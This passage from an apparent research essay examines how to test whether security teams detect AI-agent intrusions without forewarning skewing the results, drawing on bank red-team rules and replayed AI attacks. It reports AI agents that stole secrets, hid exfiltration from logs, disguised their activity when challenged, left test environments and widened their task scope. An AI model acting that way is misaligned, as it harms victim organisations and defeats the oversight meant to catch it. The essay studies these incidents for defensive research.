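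Still, the agents did hide some of their activity. They encrypted what they took from Hugging Face and sent commands through ordinary public websites, which would not look suspicious in a log. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The agent in AISI's test disguised its earlier activity after someone challenged it. Agents told to be stealthy would presumably hide more, and we can't estimate from these cases how much detection would then fall.

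Far more evidence may exist than anyone has published. ITPro reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking into tens of thousands of breaches by their own agents. If so, a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of victims who had noticed to within about 5 percentage points. Each victim would need to show from its own records when it first became suspicious, as Hugging Face could with its revoked credentials, because an organisation that has just learned of a breach has a reason to claim it already knew. The sample would have to include intrusions that victims stopped early. For the other intrusions, researchers would need to record how soon the developer told the victim, since a victim notified after a day has had less time to notice than one notified after three months.

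## How trial designers recreate routine conditions

Real AI intrusions happen under routine conditions, but investigators can't repeat them and rarely know how many went unnoticed. In a trial, the organisers know exactly what the attacker did and can run the attack again, but the defenders are usually expecting it. To get closer to routine work while keeping that control, designers can hide the attack, make it rare, or surround it with ordinary work. Each method restores only some of the conditions of a normal shift, so a good trial would combine several.

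### Secret tests at banks

Financial regulators in Europe have made the no-notice assessment a formal procedure. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes the TIBER-EU framework, under which testers imitate criminals or state hackers and attack a bank's live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some banks, insurers, payment firms and trading venues to undergo similar attacks, called threat-led penetration tests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules.

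The Commission assumes that security staff who knew about a test would be "more observant and alert than during normal working conditions", which would alter the result. It does not estimate the size of the effect.

Under the DORA rules, only the testers, the company that supplies intelligence on likely attackers, the responsible authority, the firm's management body and a "control team" may know about the test. The control team manages the test from inside the firm, as trusted agents do elsewhere, and must consult the authority's test managers before it involves any defender. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping this team as small as possible. It also warns that if a firm improperly tells its defenders, it might not receive the attestation that its test met the rules. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks under both TIBER-EU and DORA. Tests are normally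 three years apart, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

The Bank of England has run a similar programme, CBEST, since 2014. Under the Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, only a "control group" of staff may know about the test. The regulator must approve every addition to the group, which usually includes just one expert for each system under test, and the firm must report at once if it suspects that the test is no longer secret. A related British scheme, STAR-FS, reviews a firm's threat intelligence only after the attack, to avoid drawing the attention of other staff, according to the Bank's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Maturity Assessment Guide* (2024).

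Keeping a test secret from the defenders preserves more of their routine work than any other method. They have their usual network, tools, colleagues and alerts, and no special reason to look harder. Such tests still differ from real attacks in several ways.

The defenders can't always finish their response. The ECB advises the control team to let an investigation run, but to step in if the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or file a police report. The test therefore shows whether they would try to expel the intruder, but not always whether they would succeed.

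The control team also helps testers who get stuck, for example by giving them access to an internal system. The defenders then have no chance to detect the break-in that the testers skipped. Trial designers should calculate separate detection rates for the activity before and after such help.

If the defenders discover the test, the firm has to propose a way to continue it in secret. As a last resort, the testers and defenders may work together openly, and the European Commission counts this period towards the 12-week minimum. So the length of the test alone doesn't show how long the defenders were unaware of it.

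A twelve-week testing period also doesn't make attacks rare, since the testers may be active for much of it. The ECB chose that length so that the testers could complete every stage of a realistic attack.

These tests are too slow and expensive to repeat often. The ECB's weekly workload estimates imply that the head of the control team spends about 400 to 950 hours on a single test over roughly 60 weeks. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months can't wait that long for one result.

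### One attack in two months

If organisers have to tell the defenders about a trial, they can still be vague about when it will happen. If the defenders know that an AI will attack for 16 hours at some point in the next 60 days, the attack takes up 16 of the 1,440 hours they are watching, or about 1%.

The earlier example of a SOC with 100 false alerts a day shows how much this could help. An attack adds two real alerts, the analyst's d′ is 2, and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm:

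| What the analyst expects | Share of alerts that are real | Hit rate at the best criterion |
|---|---|---|
| An attack today | 2 in 102 | 84% |
| One attack in the next 5 days | 2 in 502 | 58% |
| One attack in the next 60 days | 2 in 6,002 | 15% |
| One attack every 100 days, as in routine work | 2 in 10,002 | 10% |

With a 60-day window, the analyst is almost as sceptical as in routine work. A five-day window, the length of Defence Cyber Marvel, does much less to recreate that scepticism.

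These figures apply to the start of the window. If 50 days pass quietly and the analyst is confident of not having missed an attack, the attack must come in the last ten days, and the best hit rate rises to about 44%. On the last day it reaches 84%. Organisers can avoid this by giving each day the same 1-in-60 chance of an attack and setting no deadline. The analyst then learns nothing from the wait, but there is a 36% chance that no attack will have begun by the end of day 60.

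Even this trial makes attacks too common for some SOCs. One every 60 days is roughly three times NCSA's rate of successful attacks.

The main drawback is that this design produces few results. If a study needed 75 attacks with a vague warning, a single SOC that received one every 60 days would take more than 12 years. Each attack would also span only two or three of the 180 eight-hour shifts in its window, so the result would depend heavily on who was working. The Pentagon's permanent red team keeps defenders similarly uncertain, but it doesn't use a fixed attack that researchers could repeat.

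### Weeks without an attack

If every trial contains an attack, defenders can get a perfect score by reporting one every time. Organisers can expose this by including periods without an attack.

Suppose forewarned defenders report an intrusion in 90% of the weeks that contain one, but also in 40% of the weeks that don't. In routine work, the same team reports an intrusion in 60% of the weeks that contain one and 5% of the weeks that don't. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.5 with the warning and 1.9 without it, so the forewarned team is slightly worse at telling the two kinds of week apart. It catches more attacks only because it is readier to report them. Organisers who looked only at weeks with an attack would wrongly conclude that the warning had made the team much better.

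The defenders need to know that some weeks will have no attack. Otherwise they may keep searching until they find something that looks like one. Weeks without an attack also let the organisers see how much ordinary business the team disrupts by investigating harmless activity.

A few quiet weeks give only a rough estimate of a team's false-alarm rate. If a team raises no false alarms in ten quiet weeks, the 95% confidence interval still extends to 31% of weeks. Organisers should therefore also record how analysts handled each harmless alert, since even one week contains hundreds.

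A working network may contain a real intruder even in a "quiet" week, so someone has to investigate every reported intrusion before counting it as a false alarm. This is easier on a cyber range, where the organisers know what happened, but very little happens there unless they arrange it.

### Realistic noise

A simulated company needs simulated employees, which can be scripts or AI agents that sign in, send emails and open files to produce ordinary traffic. Producing the right kind of harmless alert is harder. About half of NCSA's later alerts were benign triggers, so a convincing range needs administrators who work at odd hours, unannounced new software, and perhaps a product whose name resembles a database command.

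Organisers could instead use recorded alerts from a real SOC. These would have realistic variety, but nobody knows for certain which of them were harmless. If one of the alerts that NCSA's researchers could not explain came from a real attack, and an analyst reported it during a trial, the organisers would wrongly count the report as a false alarm.

Before adding any attack, the organisers could run the simulated company for a week and compare its alerts with those of a working SOC. The two should match in alerts per analyst, mix of tools and severity ratings. In the SANS Institute's 2025 survey, 85% of analysts named alerts from individual computers as their main trigger for a response, according to CXO Insight ME (2025). A simulation with busy network traffic but idle employee computers would therefore lack the alerts that analysts respond to most.

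Noise makes defenders work harder for each detection, but it doesn't stop them expecting an attack, so it works best together with an uncertain start time.

### Ordinary shifts and other duties

CXO Insight ME also reports that 82% of the SOCs in the SANS survey operate around the clock. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the week, so an attack that starts at a random time has about a three-in-four chance of starting outside office hours. Trials run only during office hours leave out nights and weekends, when NCSA discovered fewer attacks.

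To keep staffing realistic, organisers should settle the rota before anyone learns the date, and not let managers cancel leave or move their best analysts onto the shift. The *Red Team Engagement Guide* from TrustedSec, which sells simulated attacks, gives a good reason for this. It says the real value of a secret test lies in the moments when a SOC has to decide whether to investigate properly or close an alert "because it's Friday and they're tired".

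TrustedSec also recommends telling the SOC's manager in advance, which makes it easier to prevent a panic. But the manager may then unintentionally distort the measurement by putting stronger people on duty or asking more questions than usual. If a manager has to know, somebody else should control the rota.

Other duties are hard to simulate convincingly, so it is better to leave analysts at their own desks and add the trial's alerts to the queue they already handle. They then still have their usual colleagues to answer, customers to phone and reports to finish.

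### Planting threats in daily work

Airports test screeners during routine work with threat image projection software, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the software displays a message that the item was artificial and records a success. The airport gets a steady supply of test results without sending a real weapon through the checkpoint.

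Evans and colleagues used the same idea when they hid mammograms in a clinic's routine work, and Houston's forensic laboratory uses it when it gives its staff invented cases. A SOC could do this by running a harmless program on a decoy computer to imitate the copying of passwords. This would test whether an analyst opens the alert and recognises the problem. Planting a sequence of alerts could also test whether analysts connect them.

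A planted threat can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure, as Wolfe and colleagues' bursts of frequent targets did in the laboratory. An airport may welcome some extra alertness, but a researcher who wants to know how screeners perform without planted threats has to allow for it.

The size of this effect depends on how many threats the organisers plant. Suppose the SOC with 100 false alerts a day normally faces one attack every 100 days, and the organisers plant an imitation attack every week. If the analysts treat real and planted attacks alike, the hit rate at the best criterion rises from 10% to 52%, and false alarms rise from about one every three weeks to nearly three a day. The trial would then be a poor measure of how the SOC worked before, although planting attacks this often might be a sensible way to run a SOC.

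Evans and colleagues limited the problem by planting their cases slowly. A SOC could likewise plant a few attacks a year, but they would also have to look genuine. If analysts learn that planted alerts always involve the same computer, their success on those alerts will be weak evidence of how they handle real ones.

### Replaying a recorded AI attack

Planting a convincing AI intrusion takes much more than a single alert. At the Black Hat USA 2026 conference, Jayson Grace and Martin Wendiggensen of the security company Dreadnode described a system that could help. They built it to test AI defenders, but much of it would also suit tests of human defenders.

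An AI attacker first breaks into a test network. The system saves the attacker's actions and the state of the network, then builds an equivalent environment and sends it the recorded logs at their original speed. The AI defender can't tell the replay from a live attack. The system determines what happened from the output of the attacker's tools and ignores unsupported claims of success in the attacking model's output.

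Dreadnode needed replays because an AI attacker takes a different route each time. Without replays, the company could not tell whether a defender's score had risen because the defender had improved or because the attack was easier. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes the same variation between runs. In a trial of human defenders, it would be just as hard to tell whether they did better because of a warning or because they faced a clumsy attacker.

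Adapting the system to a working SOC would take several steps:

1. An AI agent attacks an isolated copy of part of the organisation's network while the organisers record the logs.
2. The organisers change the names, accounts and times in the recording to fit the real network, and remove anything that could do harm.
3. They feed the logs into the SOC's monitoring system, where its own rules raise alerts in the usual queue.
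4. They record when somebody opens an alert, recognises an attack and orders a response.
5. A trusted agent intercepts that order before it affects a real machine.

The third step matters because the organisation's own tools then generate the alerts. Organisers who replay ready-made alerts instead can isolate the effect of forewarning on the analysts, but they cannot measure what happens when forewarned staff tighten the detection rules.

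If the attack is a recording, an analyst who phones the employee whose account appears in the logs will learn that nothing happened, and one who inspects the computer will find no trace of an intruder. The organisers could prepare a few decoy computers and fictitious employees months in advance to give them a believable history, but this would be difficult in a small company where everyone knows everyone.

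A recorded attacker also can't react. If the analysts decide to isolate a computer ten minutes into the attack, a live agent might switch to another, while the recording continues as if nothing had happened. The replay is a fair test up to the defenders' first intervention, but it can't show whether they would have expelled the intruder. Dreadnode's own defender has the same limit, because it investigates and recommends a response but doesn't carry one out.

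Replaying a recorded attack would make detection look too easy if the agent had attacked an undefended range and had no reason to be quiet. The organisers should include attacks by agents that were told to avoid detection and lost points for setting off alerts.

Replays are cheap enough to use many times. In Dreadnode's demonstration, the attacker took 175 actions in 34 minutes, and running the agents cost $8.41. The company estimates that its test network can produce about 240,000 different attack sequences. Attacks are therefore no longer scarce, but analysts can face only a few replays a year before they start to expect them.

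### Consent and trust

Staff may reasonably object to a secret test that records their mistakes. A SOC could seek their consent in advance, as Evans and colleagues did with the radiologists. If staff agreed once a year to tests at unspecified times, they would know that a test might come, but the warning would cover so many days that it should have little effect on any single shift.

The follow-up to a test probably matters as much as consent. The European Commission requires the control team's leader to tell the defenders about the test once the active phase ends, and both sides must review their actions together within ten weeks of that date. The ECB also stresses that a TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail. An employer that used the results to discipline individuals would give analysts a reason to hide uncertain decisions, or to report everything.

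Secrecy also burdens the people who keep it. The ECB acknowledges that control team members may struggle to do their normal jobs without raising suspicion. They may have to watch colleagues spend a night investigating an attack that the control team knows is harmless. Organisers should count the time lost to such investigations among the trial's drawbacks.

### Confusing tests with real attacks

When a SOC starts to investigate, someone must quickly find out whether the activity is part of the test. TrustedSec advises the organisation's contact person to ask the red team. If the activity isn't theirs, the defenders should follow their normal procedure for a real attack. If it is, the contact person should let the defenders continue until they are about to disrupt the business, for example by restarting critical systems. Under TIBER-EU, the control team's leader may suspend a test if someone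 discovers a real intruder.

The more dangerous mistake is to dismiss a real attack as a test, as OpenAI's staff in effect did when they let an evaluation continue after a port sweep. Frequent tests make this mistake more tempting. Suppose a SOC faces two successful real attacks a year. With one secret test every three years, one in seven attacks it could discover would be a test. With a planted attack every week, 96% would be tests. Analysts should therefore respond in full until a trusted agent tells them to stop, and never decide for themselves that something is probably a test.

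### Why not use a live AI attacker?

The most realistic test would have an AI agent attack a working network. Few organisations are likely to accept that risk after AI agents left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems in 2026. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also reports agents that expanded the scope of their task. Even experienced human testers can crash a system or expose data, and an agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone notices that it has misunderstood its instructions.

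The DORA rules are written for tests run by people. An external red team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The team may not attack systems outside the agreed scope and must report to the control team at least once a week. Weekly reports are of little use for supervising an AI attacker that finishes in half an hour.

Having a person approve each action instead could slow the attack considerably. If each of the 175 actions in Dreadnode's demonstration took one minute to approve, the attack would last nearly three and a half hours instead of 34 minutes, giving defenders about six times as long to notice it. A replay runs at the original speed and keeps the agent off the working network. For tests of detection, these advantages should usually outweigh the loss of a live opponent.

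### What a trial should report

A detection rate means little without an account of what the defenders knew. The organisers should state whether the defenders knew the date, the length of the window, the likely target and that the attacker was an AI. They should also say how long the defenders had to prepare and whether they changed their tools or staffing. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Template* (2020) provides a precedent, since the signatory confirms that, to the best of their knowledge, the test took place without "the foreknowledge of the Blue Team". A DORA attestation must include the dates of the test and the length of the active phase, but it need not include such a statement.

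The organisers should then report how many attacks got through each of the five steps from recording to response. In this invented example, a SOC faces 100 attacks under each condition, and the organisers have already set aside those that software blocked on its own:

| Step reached | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Computers recorded the activity | 95 | 95 |
| A tool raised an alert | 80 | 80 |
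| Someone opened the alert | 78 | 60 |
| That person recognised an attack | 72 | 42 |
| Someone ordered a response in time | 60 | 25 |

If the organisers published only the last row, readers would see that the warning helped but not how. The full table shows that the tools performed equally well with and without the warning, and that the whole difference came from the people. Much of the gap would therefore not apply to an organisation that relies on automatic blocking. Automatic blocks need their own count for this reason, with a note of any settings that changed before the trial.

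Trial designers need to record when each human step happened, as well as whether it did. The European Commission requires defenders to list the actions they detected at each stage of the attack, together with the matching log entries. But defenders write this list after receiving the testers' report. Unless they also record when a person first read each alert, they could count an alert as a detection even if nobody opened it until the test was over.

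Dreadnode's demonstration shows that a single detection rate can be misleading. The system counted 91% of the attacker's actions as detected, but the AI defender missed three of the four credential thefts. It classified one as ordinary file access and another as the start of a service, and found no activity for the third. For the fourth, it detected only the request that led to the theft. Some of its detections also came after the attack had ended.

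### The same attack with and without a warning

With these methods, researchers could directly measure how advance notice affects detection. They would record ten AI attacks and adapt them to each participating SOC. For each SOC, they would randomly select five attacks to replay in announced weeks and replay the other five without warning. Fifteen SOCs would provide 75 attacks under each condition, roughly the number needed to detect a difference as large as the one Evans and colleagues found in radiologists.

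Each SOC would see a given recording only once, because analysts might remember it. The random choice would differ between SOCs, so that an unusually noisy attack came with a warning in only some of them. Some announced weeks would contain no attack, and the researchers would count false alarms in every week. They would also leave a gap after each announced week so defenders could return to their usual habits.

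Comparing each SOC with itself removes most of the differences between organisations, which were large in CISA's two assessments. The 75 results still wouldn't be fully independent, because many of the same people would face the five attacks in each SOC. Adding more SOCs would therefore be more useful than running more attacks in each one. Five unannounced replays a year would also make attacks a little less rare. In the example with 100 false alerts a day, they would raise the best routine hit rate from 10% to about 19%, so the study would somewhat understate the effect of a warning.

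The researchers could also find out why the warning helped. In half of the announced weeks, they would freeze the rota and the detection rules, so that only the defenders' expectations changed. In the other half, the SOC could prepare as it liked. The difference between the unannounced weeks and the frozen ones would be the effect of expecting an attack, and any further improvement in the other announced weeks would come from preparation.

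This would still not measure every difference between a trial on a cyber range and routine work, because the analysts would remain on their own network. To measure the rest, the same analysts would have to face similar recordings on an unfamiliar range. If they caught 85% of announced attacks at their own desks and 70% on the range, the unfamiliar surroundings would have offset 15 points of the improvement from the warning.
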